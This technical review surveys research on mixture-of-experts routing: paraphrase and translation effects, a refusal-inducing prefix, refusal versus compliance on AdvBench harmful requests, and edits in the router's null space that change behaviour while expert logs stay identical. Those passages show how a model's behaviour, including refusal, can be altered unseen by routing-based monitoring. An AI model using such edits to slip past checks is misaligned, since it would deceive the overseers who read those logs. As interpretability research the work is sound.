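Rewording a prompt will probably change expert selection somewhat. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) found in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* that a token's expert path predicts its part of speech with high accuracy in six models. Ternovtsii and Bilak matched 15 function words, such as conjunctions, with content words of similar frequency, and their small model's routers still separated the two groups in every layer. Changing "please decide soon" to "a quick decision would help" replaces a verb with a noun, so it would probably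 change which experts are selected even though the request is the same.

The nearest published test varies the instruction around a fixed sentence. In *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, Li and Zhou (2024) tested DeepSeekMoE-16B on 6,216 sentence pairs with nine instructions. One instruction asked for the meaning of a sentence in one word, and others asked for its sentiment, tone or grammatical structure. Under each instruction, they scored each pair's similarity once from the router's weights and once from the hidden state. They then compared the similarity rankings across instructions. The average rank correlation was 0.63 for routing weights and 0.52 for hidden states.

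Li and Zhou conclude that routing is more robust than the hidden state to the choice of prompt. But a rank correlation does not measure how many experts changed. If a new instruction sent every sentence to different experts in the same systematic way, the pairs would keep the same order and the correlation would be 1. The comparison with hidden states is also uneven, because the routing weights came from all layers and the hidden state from only the last. Because the nine instructions differ in meaning, routing that stayed the same across them would not obviously be better.

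*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) compared differently worded prompts for the same type of task. The study ran OLMoE on 20 prompts each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, generated 32 tokens per prompt, and pooled the expert counts in every layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.84 for two prompts of the same type and 0.62 for two of different types. Simulated random routing fell between the two. A simple classifier given only the expert counts identified the type of task 92.5% of the time. The types were easiest to tell apart around layer 13 of 16.

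These prompts are different questions, not paraphrases, and prompts about code probably share vocabulary as well as a task. Their scores are still a useful baseline for testing paraphrases. Two unrelated coding questions already score about 0.84 on this measure, so the same score for a paraphrase would show only that the new prompt is still about code.

Wang and colleagues asked one model, Ling-mini, to explain a concept in plain language and then in mathematical language. Expert usage was nearly identical over the two prompts, though it could diverge during the answers. Prompts about different concepts also produced nearly identical usage, so the match cannot be attributed to the shared concept.

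The missing experiment could use the design in *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), which studies a different kind of router that sends each question to one of several whole models. The paper sorts rewordings into five levels, from slight edits to thorough reformulations, and reports the share at each level that goes to the same model as the original question. Separate scores are useful because a router that switches models only after heavy rewording is more dependable than one that switches after a slight edit, even if their averages are similar.

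The test needs two changes before it can be applied to expert selection. It should measure how many experts two runs share instead of whether their selections match exactly, since two runs can share seven experts out of eight. It also shouldn't treat every routing change after a paraphrase as an error. The original test assumes that the best model for a question stays the same however the question is worded, but a different word may require a different expert.

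Each paraphrase therefore needs a control, which is an edit of about the same size that changes the meaning. For "Summarise this contract in two sentences", the paraphrase could be "Give a two-sentence summary of this contract" and the control "Give a two-sentence criticism of this contract". If the contract follows the instruction, the tester can compare the experts chosen for each of its tokens across the prompts. If overlap with the original is 0.85 for the paraphrase and 0.84 for the control, the router is responding to the new wording, or simply to any change. If the control's overlap is 0.60 instead, the meaning also affects which experts are chosen.

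### Translating the text

Translation, which replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning, is the most drastic rewording for which routing measurements exist. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared English passages with their translations into 12 languages, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They averaged the router probabilities over each passage, because the tokens of a translation do not line up with those of the original. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the English version, adjusting for routing that becomes more concentrated in later layers.

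Divergence was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. OLMoE, a largely English model, showed this pattern for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts in its first layer regardless of the language, and Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain why.

They also compared medical and mathematical texts with general ones, all in English. Here routing diverged most in the middle layers, the reverse of the pattern across languages, though the effect was weaker. Together the two comparisons suggest that routing in the middle layers depends relatively little on a text's language and more on its subject.

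The models answered questions about the same passages best in the languages whose middle-layer routing was most like that of English. The correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and from −0.40 to −0.60 in those of gpt-oss-20b. In Bambara, where the models did little better than chance, divergence stayed high throughout. High divergence can therefore mean that the model did not recover the meaning of the text, so that the translation did not preserve meaning for that model. Related languages such as Bengali and Assamese also have similar routing, but Bandarkar and colleagues judge that this explains only a small part of the correlation.

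Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same layer pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using reading-comprehension questions about passages from the same collection. Both studies pooled the tokens of each text, so they show that translations use the middle-layer experts in similar proportions, but not that a word and its translation go to the same experts.

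#### Removing the experts a language relies on

Chen and colleagues then tested whether these differences matter. For each of ten languages, they identified the 15 most-used experts in each layer. An expert counted as exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of its usage across the ten. They masked a language's exclusive experts in five layers at a time and gave the model mathematics problems in that language. The table shows the average over eight languages and the results for two that reacted very differently.

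| Layers masked | Correct answers, average | Correct, Swahili | Correct, French | Answers in the right language, average | Right language, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| First five | 73.1% | 6.8% | 87.2% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Middle five | 83.6% | 48.0% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Last five | 78.4% | 20.4% | 88.0% | 56.9% | 3.6% |

With the early experts masked, the model often misread problems in Swahili and Bengali. Masking the late experts did not reduce accuracy in French, but the model almost stopped answering in French. Consistent with this, Bandarkar and colleagues also found that in the last layers, the tokens of a non-English passage share far more experts with each other than English tokens do. A small group of late experts seems to specialise in producing languages other than English.

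Masking another language's exclusive experts had little effect, so the damage did not come simply from masking experts. The result for the middle layers is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues found, and therefore masked, fewer exclusive experts there. They take the result as evidence that these layers work the same way for every language, but masking equal numbers of experts at each depth would be a fairer comparison.

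#### Steering other languages towards English experts

If a model does worse in Swahili partly because it does not use the experts it uses in English, promoting those experts should help. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts that were used much more on English mathematics problems than on general English text. In the middle layers, they raised those experts' router scores by half a standard deviation or, in gpt-oss-20b, forced their selection for every token. They did the same with medical experts and medical questions, using whichever strength of intervention worked for each model.

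| Model | Layers steered | Mathematics experts promoted | Mathematics, other languages | Mathematics, English | Medicine, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 95.2% → 94.8% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 88.0% → 85.6% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 89.6% → 89.2% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

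The average gains are small but appear in all three models and both subjects, and Bandarkar and colleagues report that they are statistically significant across languages. Results for individual languages vary much more. In mathematics, the Swahili score rose 9.6 points in gpt-oss-20b, while the Thai score fell 4.4 points in Qwen3. Each language had 250 problems, so one problem is worth 0.4 points.

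English scores in mathematics fell slightly in all three models. This is consistent with the idea that the models already use these experts well in English, so promoting them further interferes. Steering layers just outside the chosen range lowered accuracy, and suppressing experts never raised it.

It is less clear that the gains come from routing tokens as the model does in English. The gpt-oss-20b intervention made every token use the chosen experts, even if the model used them for only about 35% of tokens in English mathematics, so it exceeded the English pattern rather than reproducing it. Bandarkar and colleagues also tuned the selection threshold and steering strength for each model, which may have inflated the results.

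Chen and colleagues tried a related method on Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layers 10 to 39, they promoted experts that English and Chinese share, in proportion to how strongly each expert was associated with one of the two languages. Average accuracy on mathematics problems in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7% when that language was English and to 81.5% when it was Chinese. Both results are for the best steering strength the researchers tried, so they probably overstate the gain on new problems.

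Nearly two-thirds of the average gain with English came from Swahili, which rose from 52.8% to 60.0%. The results by language only weakly support Chen and colleagues' claim that steering works best between related languages. German, a close relative of English, gained nothing when steered with English and 0.8 points with Chinese. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, as it would be with 125 problems per language, so a difference of 0.8 points is one problem.

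### Different solutions to the same problem

The competition solutions that Wang and colleagues collected, from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), can differ in method as well as wording. Two solutions to the same problem by different people shared about 60% of their most-used experts, and so did two solutions to different problems by the same person. This held in every layer, including the middle layers, where translations look most alike.

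The result could mean that a model's writing style affects routing as much as the problem does. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a text's content from the experts it activates. But solutions by different models also differ in length, method and number of false starts, and the experiment does not separate these from style.

It also doesn't show whether sharing a problem raises the overlap. Each comparison changed only one thing: the problem, the model that wrote the solution, or the random seed. None compared solutions by different models to different problems. If such pairs also shared about 60% of their most-used experts, that would be the background level for competition mathematics. If they shared 40%, the problem and the model that wrote the solution would each account for a good part of the overlap.

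## Testing a change of instruction, response or intent

A tester can also keep the topic fixed and change the instruction, the response or the intent. The tester can ask the model to summarise or criticise the same contract, the model can answer a request or refuse it, and two requests on the same subject can have harmless or harmful aims.

Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so an instruction can affect the experts chosen for the words of a contract only if it comes before the contract. For the same reason, a response cannot change the routing of the request it answers.

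| What changes | Tokens to compare | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, or other text added before the request, such as a worked demonstration | The request, which is identical in both runs | A neutral addition of the same length |
| The response, supplied by teacher forcing | An identical message placed after each response | Two differently worded responses of the same kind |
| The user's intent | Unchanged words that come after the edit | An edit of the same size that leaves the intent alone |

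The gpt-oss models have a built-in way to test a change of instruction. According to OpenAI, a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", sets one of three reasoning levels. Changing one word in that line changes how long the model reasons without altering the user's request.

### Refusing and complying with the same request

In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues tested all three kinds of change. To test a change of response, they took harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection used in safety research, and paired each with a refusal and a compliant answer. They fed both responses to three models by teacher forcing and used refusals of different requests as the control.

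They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between router probabilities and averaged it over tokens and layers. They also pooled the router weights over each response, listed the eight experts with the most weight in every layer, and counted how many appeared in both lists.

| Model | Divergence, refusal and compliance | Divergence, refusals of different requests | Top experts in common (of 8), refusal and compliance | The same, refusals of different requests |
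|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0434 | 0.2466 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0135 | 0.3491 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0054 | 0.0309 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

In every model, switching from refusal to compliance changed routing less than switching to another request, which served as the control. The size of the gap depends on the measure. In Qwen3, the divergence between refusal and compliance was 26 times smaller than in the control, but the lists of top experts differed by only about half an expert less. The figures also need to be compared with a baseline from the same model, because DeepSeek's control has a lower divergence than the refusal and compliance pairs in gpt-oss.

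Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's expert paths can stay largely the same whether it refuses or complies. The lists of top experts can't establish this, because pooling a whole response can hide changes in the routes of individual tokens.

The divergences are also puzzling. A refusal and a compliant answer normally contain different words, whereas refusals of different requests often open with the same stock phrases. Since word identity strongly affects routing, one would expect the refusals to resemble each other more than they did. Including the request in the averages would explain the result, because its routing is identical in both runs, but the paper specifies that the averages cover only the response. The paper doesn't print the responses, so it is hard to judge how much wording they shared. Comparing routing on an identical message placed after each response would avoid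 this problem.

### Adding a prefix that induces refusal

To test a change of instruction, Zhang and colleagues placed the same prefix, designed to make the model refuse, before harmless coding and translation requests. The coding requests came from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the translation requests came from a collection of Cherokee and English sentences. When they compared a request with and without the prefix, they used only the request's tokens. They also compared coding requests with translation requests when both had the prefix. Because the two tasks have no matching tokens, they pooled the routing over each request for this comparison.

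| Comparison | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Coding requests, without and with the prefix | 0.0098 |
| Translation requests, without and with the prefix | 0.0346 |
| Coding and translation, both with the prefix | 0.3379 |
| Coding and translation, both without the prefix | 0.4149 |
| Coding and harmful requests | 0.5217 |
| Translation and harmful requests | 0.7072 |

The last figure is above 0.69, the maximum with natural logarithms, so the scale probably runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the prefix changed routing by about 0.01 to 0.03. Changing the task when both requests had the prefix changed routing by 0.34, roughly 10 to 34 times as much. The prefix also seems to have made routing for the two tasks slightly more alike, since the divergence between them was 0.41 without it.

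The selected experts can change even when the divergence is small. In the earlier example of a near tie, the router replaced one of eight experts at a divergence of 0.000008. At a divergence of 0.0098, a large share of tokens could therefore have a different set of experts. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tokens kept the same experts.

The comparison between tasks has a different problem because it changes almost every word as well as the task. Results from Hayashi and colleagues give a sense of how much the words matter. Among their C programs that compiled to different code, the average Jaccard similarity between expert sets was 0.483 where two programs had the same token and 0.175 where they had different ones. All of these programs answered a single prompt, so the similarity fell by nearly two-thirds with no change of task or topic.

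A fairer test would set two tasks for the same passage. One prompt could begin "Translate the following description into French" and the other "Write a function that fits the following description", each followed by the same description. The tester could then compare the effects of the task and the refusal prefix on the same tokens.

Zhang and colleagues do not name the model they used for this test, and they give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also do not report how often the prefix led to a refusal. If the model usually carried out the request anyway, the small shift would reveal little about refusing. They report no control with a neutral prefix.

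### Harmful and harmless versions of a request

To test a change of intent, Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones, keeping the topic, type of request and sentence structure as similar as they could. Instructions on how to "destroy family's happiness" became instructions on how to "create" it, and a plan to hack into a government database became a plan to protect it. The average divergence was 0.1006 for these matched pairs, compared with 0.2362 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.2282 for random pairs of harmless ones. The model and the number of pairs are again not given.

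The matched pairs diverged 43% to 44% as much as the random ones. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that this is less, but it is still a lot for requests that supposedly differ only in intent. Some pairs also changed topic. Advice on deceiving a boss at work became advice on getting a good job, and a request about breaking into someone's marriage became one about courtship. Since every pair also changed at least one content word, the figure of 0.10 mixes the effects of intent, vocabulary and sometimes topic.

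Averaging over the whole request may understate how much routing changed after the edit. In "Give me an instruction about how to destroy family's happiness", seven of the ten words come before the change, so their routing cannot differ. If each word is one token, the comparison is token by token, and this pair has the average divergence of 0.10, the last three words would average 0.33, about the same as coding and translation requests with the prefix. Random pairs tend to differ earlier, so averaging lowers their divergence less.

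A harmless edit of the same size, such as changing "create family's happiness" to "describe family's happiness", would help to isolate the effect of intent. If that edit also gave a divergence of about 0.10, the harmful aim would have no visible effect beyond that of changing a word.

### Whether routing follows the topic

Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence that routing mainly follows what a request is about, and they use this to justify a method of editing a model's behaviour without changing its expert selection. They do not rule out that some experts are associated with refusing or complying.

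Independent evidence supports part of this. Bandarkar and colleagues found that a text and its translation have similar pooled routing in the middle layers, even though they share few tokens. Hayashi and colleagues' results by layer are consistent with this. For pairs of programs that compiled to different code, routing similarity at positions with different tokens rose from 0.101 in the first layer to 0.223 in a middle layer, while similarity for identical tokens fell from 0.709 to 0.485. Shared context had therefore made the routing of different tokens more similar by the middle layers.

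The three tests in *RARE* don't separate a topic from its vocabulary. They are better evidence that the routing of a request changes little when a refusal instruction comes before it, and much more when the request's own wording changes. In the word-sense tests by Olson and colleagues, which do separate meaning from vocabulary, meaning had a real but small effect.

### Why the prompt is an incomplete guide to the answer

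The tests of the prefix and of intent logged expert selection only for the request, not for the answer. The tokens a model generates while answering can make up nearly all of a run. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b uses more than 20,000 reasoning tokens on average for each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so a 200-token prompt would be less than 1% of the run.

Wang and colleagues compared Ling-mini's expert usage on prompts that differed in concept or style and found it almost identical. Usage over the prompts was just as similar when they asked the model to solve AIME problems in different languages. Once the model began to answer, usage stayed similar for some pairs of prompts and quickly diverged for others, and the routing of the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

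This evidence comes from a few examples on one model. The near-perfect match over the prompts is partly expected, because two prompts that differ by only a few words will have similar pooled expert usage whatever those words mean. An instruction to answer in French adds very little to a prompt's average but can change every word of the answer, so a test that varies the instruction also has to log expert usage during the answer.

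Prompt routing is more informative when the requests vary widely. In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) wanted to place requests that would use the same experts on the same machine, so they had to predict expert usage before the answer began. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on two collections, one from 12 benchmarks in code, mathematics, medicine and law, and one from real multilingual conversations. For 1,000 requests in each combination of model and collection, they correlated how often each expert in each layer processed the prompt with how often it processed the answer.

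The average correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the combinations, with an overall mean of 0.69. Pairing prompts with the answers to other requests gave a correlation of 0.18. Assigning requests to machines by prompt routing, rather than in rotation, reduced the median time per generated token by 5.4% to 14.5% on average.

The two findings are compatible. Choi and colleagues show that a medical prompt and its answer tend to share some experts, and that this overlap distinguishes them from a request about code. Wang and colleagues show that two prompts with nearly the same routing can produce answers with different routing. A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in expert usage unexplained, and the effect of a small change in the instruction could easily be part of that half.

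Yu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns behind Chaos*, found a similar link in four models with 235 billion to a trillion parameters, using more than 24,000 requests. The five most-used experts in the prompt phase included about 60% of the five most-used in the answer phase. For the top 20, the figure was 90%. This is weaker evidence that a prompt predicts which experts its own answer will use, because some experts are used heavily whatever the request. Comparing mismatched prompts and answers, as Choi and colleagues did, would show how much of the overlap comes from such experts.

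In reasoning models, expert selection can also be compared between the reasoning and the final answer. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) logs the prompt, reasoning and answer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately. The model used much of the expert pool while reasoning and left more experts unused in the final answer, although the two phases shared many experts. A short answer will leave more experts unused than a long chain of reasoning even if the routing is no more selective, so these comparisons should use equal numbers of tokens.

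A single average over all the generated text can therefore mix two different patterns, and long reasoning will dominate it. Testers can avoid this by logging the phases separately or, if they don't need the reasoning, by preventing it. Hayashi and colleagues prevented it by adding an empty reasoning block to the end of the prompt, so the model went straight to writing code.

### Unrelated prompts and the late layers of gpt-oss

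Prompt routing is most clearly misleading in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b. Wang and colleagues compared a Wimbledon passage with a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The two used nearly the same experts in those layers until the model began to answer the question. Expert usage then diverged, soonest in the deepest layers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the less-used experts in late layers could be removed. They counted expert usage on one handwritten paragraph, kept the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last few layers, and measured the model's loss, which rises when the model gives the actual next tokens a lower probability. With up to two layers reduced this way, the loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. It rose substantially when the text included an answer, so testing on prompts alone would make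 the removed experts seem less important than they are.

The removed experts therefore help the model predict answers, though it hardly needs them to predict prompts. The test scored existing text, so it doesn't show how much worse the model's own writing would become. The loss rose both for answers that gpt-oss had written and for answers from elsewhere, which suggests that the effect depends on whether a token belongs to an answer rather than on who wrote it.

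#### The proposed role of the chat template

Wang and colleagues suspect that the convergence occurs because gpt-oss begins its replies in a fixed way. In OpenAI's chat format for these models, special tokens mark the start and end of each message, and a label assigns each message to a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for calls to tools and "final" for the answer the user sees. Almost every reply therefore opens with the same few markers and the word "analysis". In both examples that Wang and colleagues print, the reasoning then begins with "We need to".

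Their explanation is that hidden states in late layers represent what the model is about to write more than what it has just read. If every reply starts the same way, the hidden states become similar even for unrelated prompts, and a linear router selects similar experts. As the reasoning turns to the subject of each question, the hidden states diverge again and the router selects different experts.

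Some of their checks fit this account. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which follows instructions but does not reason before it answers, showed no comparable convergence. Removing the chat template from gpt-oss weakened the effect, although expert usage still became more similar with depth. On ten questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the late hidden states of gpt-oss were also less alike in the answers than in the questions. A dense reasoning model from another developer showed no clear gap, so training a model to reason does not seem to be enough to produce one.

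None of these checks isolates the effect of the fixed opening. ERNIE differs from gpt-oss in its architecture and training data as well as its replies, and removing the template gives gpt-oss a kind of input it rarely saw in its later training. The explanation also fits the end of the prompt better than the middle, because only the last token of the prompt comes directly before the fixed opening. The expert counts cover all 2,500 tokens of the Wimbledon passage, and nearly all of those are followed by another word about tennis.

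The model's structure offers a partial explanation that does not depend on the opening. In the last layer, the experts' output for a prompt token is used only to predict the next token. If the prompt already contains that token, the prediction is discarded. Last-layer routing over a prompt therefore cannot affect the answer, except at the prompt's final token. Training that rewards only the model's replies would do little to keep these choices distinct. This could explain why convergence does no harm in the last layer, but not why the router picks the same experts for every prompt.

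Moving the same text between roles would help separate these explanations. A tester could place the Wimbledon passage in the user's message in one run and in the model's final answer in another, then compare the late-layer experts token by token. If the model routed the passage to the narrow set of experts only when it was in the user's message, the passage's role would be responsible. To test the fixed opening, the tester would need to fine-tune copies of the model to begin their replies differently and see whether routing over the prompt still converged.

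## Which changes a router can detect, and how to edit a model without moving expert choice

Most routers multiply the hidden state by a fixed matrix, so some changes in the hidden state cannot affect which experts they select. A routing log therefore records only part of a prompt's effect on a model. Developers can also use these hidden-state changes to alter a model's answers without changing its expert choices.

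### Changes that do not affect the selection

If δ is a change in the hidden state h, the router's scores become

$$W(h+\delta)=Wh+W\delta .$$

The change affects the scores only through Wδ. If Wδ is zero, δ lies in the null space of W and every score stays the same. If Wδ has the same value for every expert, all the scores shift equally. The ranking stays the same, and so do gate weights calculated with the exponential formula, because the common factor cancels. In models that use a sigmoid function instead, an equal shift can change the gate weights.

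Suppose a layer represents each token by two numbers and selects two of three experts, A, B and C. Router 1 has the rows (1, 2) for A, (0.5, 1) for B and (−0.5, −1) for C. Router 2 has the same rows with (1, 0) added to each.

| Change | Hidden state | Scores of A, B, C, router 1 | Scores of A, B, C, router 2 | Selected by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 3.0, 1.5, −1.5 | 4.0, 2.5, −0.5 | A, B |
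| Add (2, −1) | (3, 0) | 3.0, 1.5, −1.5 | 6.0, 4.5, 1.5 | A, B |
| Add (−0.8, −1.6) | (0.2, −0.6) | −1.0, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.8, −0.3, 0.7 | B, C |

Adding (2, −1) has no effect on router 1's scores and raises all of router 2's by 2, so the selection and gate weights stay the same in both. A shorter change in another direction replaces A with C. Adding (2, −1) still changes the experts' input from (1, 1) to (3, 0), so the layer's output can change while the routing log stays the same.

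These rules apply to the hidden state as the router receives it, after normalisation. Most models in this literature normalise by dividing the vector by its overall size and multiplying each number by a learned constant. A tester who edits the residual stream before that step must include the constants in W when calculating the null space. Even then, an edit that lengthens the vector shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The ranking stays the same if the router adds no bias, but the gate weights become more even.

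### How much of the hidden state a router can read

A router with E experts can respond to at most E independent directions, and hidden states have far more dimensions than that. The table gives the figures for the six models in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* by Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026).

| Model | Dimensions of the hidden state | Routed experts | Dimensions of the null space (at least) | Share |
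|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 1,920 | 93.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 2,848 | 98.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3,968 | 96.9% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 | 96.9% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 1,474 | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 | 96.9% |

One more direction may shift all the experts' scores equally. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin and colleagues remove this shift by subtracting the average row of W from every row, which leaves at most E − 1 directions that can affect the selection. The four models they tested used all E − 1.

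A change in a random direction would therefore have almost no effect on the router, but the changes that prompts cause are not random. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the coordinates where hidden states are largest, with an average correlation of about 0.6. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the top-scoring expert from only the largest 2% of coordinates. The probes were right for 31% to 78% of tokens, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1% to 6% for probes using a random 2% of coordinates.

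### Similar hidden states and similar scores

The tighter version of Wang and colleagues' bound on score differences uses a projection Π that keeps only the r directions in which hidden states vary most:

$$\lVert W(h_1-h_2)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert W\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_1-h_2)\rVert+\lVert W(I-\Pi)(h_1-h_2)\rVert .$$

The first term is small if the two hidden states are close in those main directions. The second term covers the remaining directions, and Wang and colleagues treat it as negligible because most of the variation lies in the main ones. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, score differences were far below the bound, so the bound is a poor estimate of how much the scores of two particular tokens will differ.

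The bound works in only one direction. Router 1 gives identical scores to the hidden states (1, 1) and (3, 0), even though they are far apart. So matching expert choices are weak evidence that a layer represented two tokens the same way.

Similar scores also do not guarantee the same experts, because of near ties. Labzin and colleagues turn their rule about the routing margin, γ, into a limit on the change in the hidden state. If each wᵢ is a router row after subtracting the average row, the set cannot change as long as

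$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{\gamma}{2\max_i\lVert w_i\rVert}.$$

In the example, the margin between B and C is 3.0 and the longest such row has length 1.86, so no change shorter than about 0.80 can alter the set. The guarantee is conservative, since the shortest change that produces a tie has length 1.34.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the minor directions affect some selections. They kept only the 1,200 of 2,048 directions with the greatest variation and compared each token's experts with the original ones. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The second term of the bound may be small compared with the first but still large enough to decide between experts with nearly equal scores.

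### How load balancing affects what routers ignore

During training, many developers add a penalty, the load-balancing loss, when a router uses some experts much more than others. Wang and colleagues argue that this penalty teaches routers to ignore whatever all tokens have in common. They write each token's hidden state as

$$h_i=\mu+\xi_i ,$$

where μ is common to all tokens and the ξᵢ average to zero. The scores are then Wμ + Wξᵢ. Because Wμ is the same for every token, it gives some experts a permanent advantage unless all its entries are equal.

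The effect on the penalty is easiest to see when the scores are small. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is then nearly linear, and the average probability of expert i over all tokens is approximately

$$\bar p_i\;\approx\;\frac1E+\frac{(W\mu)_i-\overline{W\mu}}{E},$$

where the bar over Wμ means the average over experts. The ξᵢ have cancelled out. Every expert gets its equal share, 1/E, only if μ raises all the scores by the same amount. The penalty therefore pushes the router towards treating μ as an equal shift, which does not affect the selection.

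Real routers should show this only partly, since their scores are not always small and they are also trained to predict text. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not. The router also gave relatively little weight to the direction the tokens shared. In Trinity-Mini and Moonlight-16B-A3B, which were trained without this loss, the routers did not suppress that direction.

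The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because both of those models also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights in training). In Trinity-Mini, hidden states also did not grow more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress. A clean test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the loss.

If a small training batch contains only code, all its tokens share the features that mark text as code, so by this argument balancing within the batch penalises the router for responding to those features. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that models trained this way use much the same experts for every topic. If routing barely depends on topic in a test, the training set-up may therefore be the reason.

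### What the visible and invisible parts carry

Ye and colleagues use the null space to split each hidden state into two perpendicular parts. The visible part lies in the span of the router's rows, and the blind part is the remainder. For router 1, the hidden state (1, 1) splits into a visible part (0.6, 1.2) and a blind part (0.4, −0.2). The blind part doesn't affect the scores, but the selected experts process both parts.

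Ye and colleagues trained probes on text from two large web collections to find out what each part contains. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as expected, but predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. They also predicted the current layer's top expert about 67% of the time, although the blind part cannot influence that choice. The two parts are correlated, so a probe can succeed on information the router does not use.

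Other probes tested for the text's language and the token's identity and position. In all six models, the blind part contained more of this information than the visible part, which had almost none in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that routers in these layers respond to what a token does in its context rather than to its surface form.

The probes do not fully support that conclusion, because in Qwen3-30B-A3B the blind part has at least 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part, which gives a probe many more inputs. A random 128-dimensional slice of the hidden state would have been a fairer comparison. The result also does not mean that word identity hardly matters for routing. In a middle layer of the model that Hayashi and colleagues tested, the same token in two programs had much more similar expert sets than different tokens did. A word usually has the same function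 wherever it appears, so a router could follow the function and still send most repetitions of the word to similar experts.

Clustering gives better evidence. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens in gpt-oss-20b by how similar their visible parts were across layers 8 to 16, then did the same with the blind parts. Ten tokens drawn from a blind cluster were almost always the same token, with an average of 1.1 distinct tokens, compared with 4.3 for visible clusters. An automated check rated at least 95% of clusters of both kinds as interpretable. Grouping tokens by their actual expert paths gave similar results. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

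The visible part also changed much more from one layer to the next than the blind part did. Ye and colleagues describe this change as a rotation. Labzin and colleagues found that some of it comes from a difference in coordinates, because each router has its own matrix. After they aligned the layers' coordinates, a single linear rule predicted the next layer's visible state with an R² of 0.39 to 0.71 in four models (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.03 to 0.22 without alignment. The information that routers use therefore carries over between layers more than a direct comparison suggests.

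#### The colon

In one example, Ye and colleagues had several language models write texts in which a colon marked a type in program code, introduced a list or explanation, or separated hours from minutes. They then traced the top-scoring expert for 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In side-by-side plots, the paths for the three uses formed visibly different bundles, even though the token was the same.

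Context clearly changes the route of a fixed token here, but the colon's function may not be the reason. Colons in type annotations always appeared in code, and those in times appeared between digits, so the paths could reflect the kind of text or the neighbouring tokens. Comparing two uses of the colon within Python, such as a type annotation and a dictionary entry, would keep the kind of text constant. The paths were also compared only by eye, with no measure of how well they separate the uses. Testing whether the path affects what the model does next requires forcing tokens onto other paths, as *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) does in the same model.

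### Why steering vectors disturb routing

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They usually build one by recording hidden states on two contrasting sets of examples, such as truthful and false answers, and subtracting one set's average from the other's.

Adding a steering vector u to the hidden state adds Wu to the router's scores. When researchers add u at every token, it acts like a new version of μ and favors the same experts throughout the text. Training has not made the router insensitive to this direction, so the selection can change for many tokens at once.

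In *RARE*, Zhang and colleagues tested four existing steering methods on Mixtral. The average success rate was 9.5%, but it rose to 51.8% when the steered model kept the expert choices from an unsteered run. Their explanation is that the steering vectors come from a model using its normal experts and have a different effect when other experts process them.

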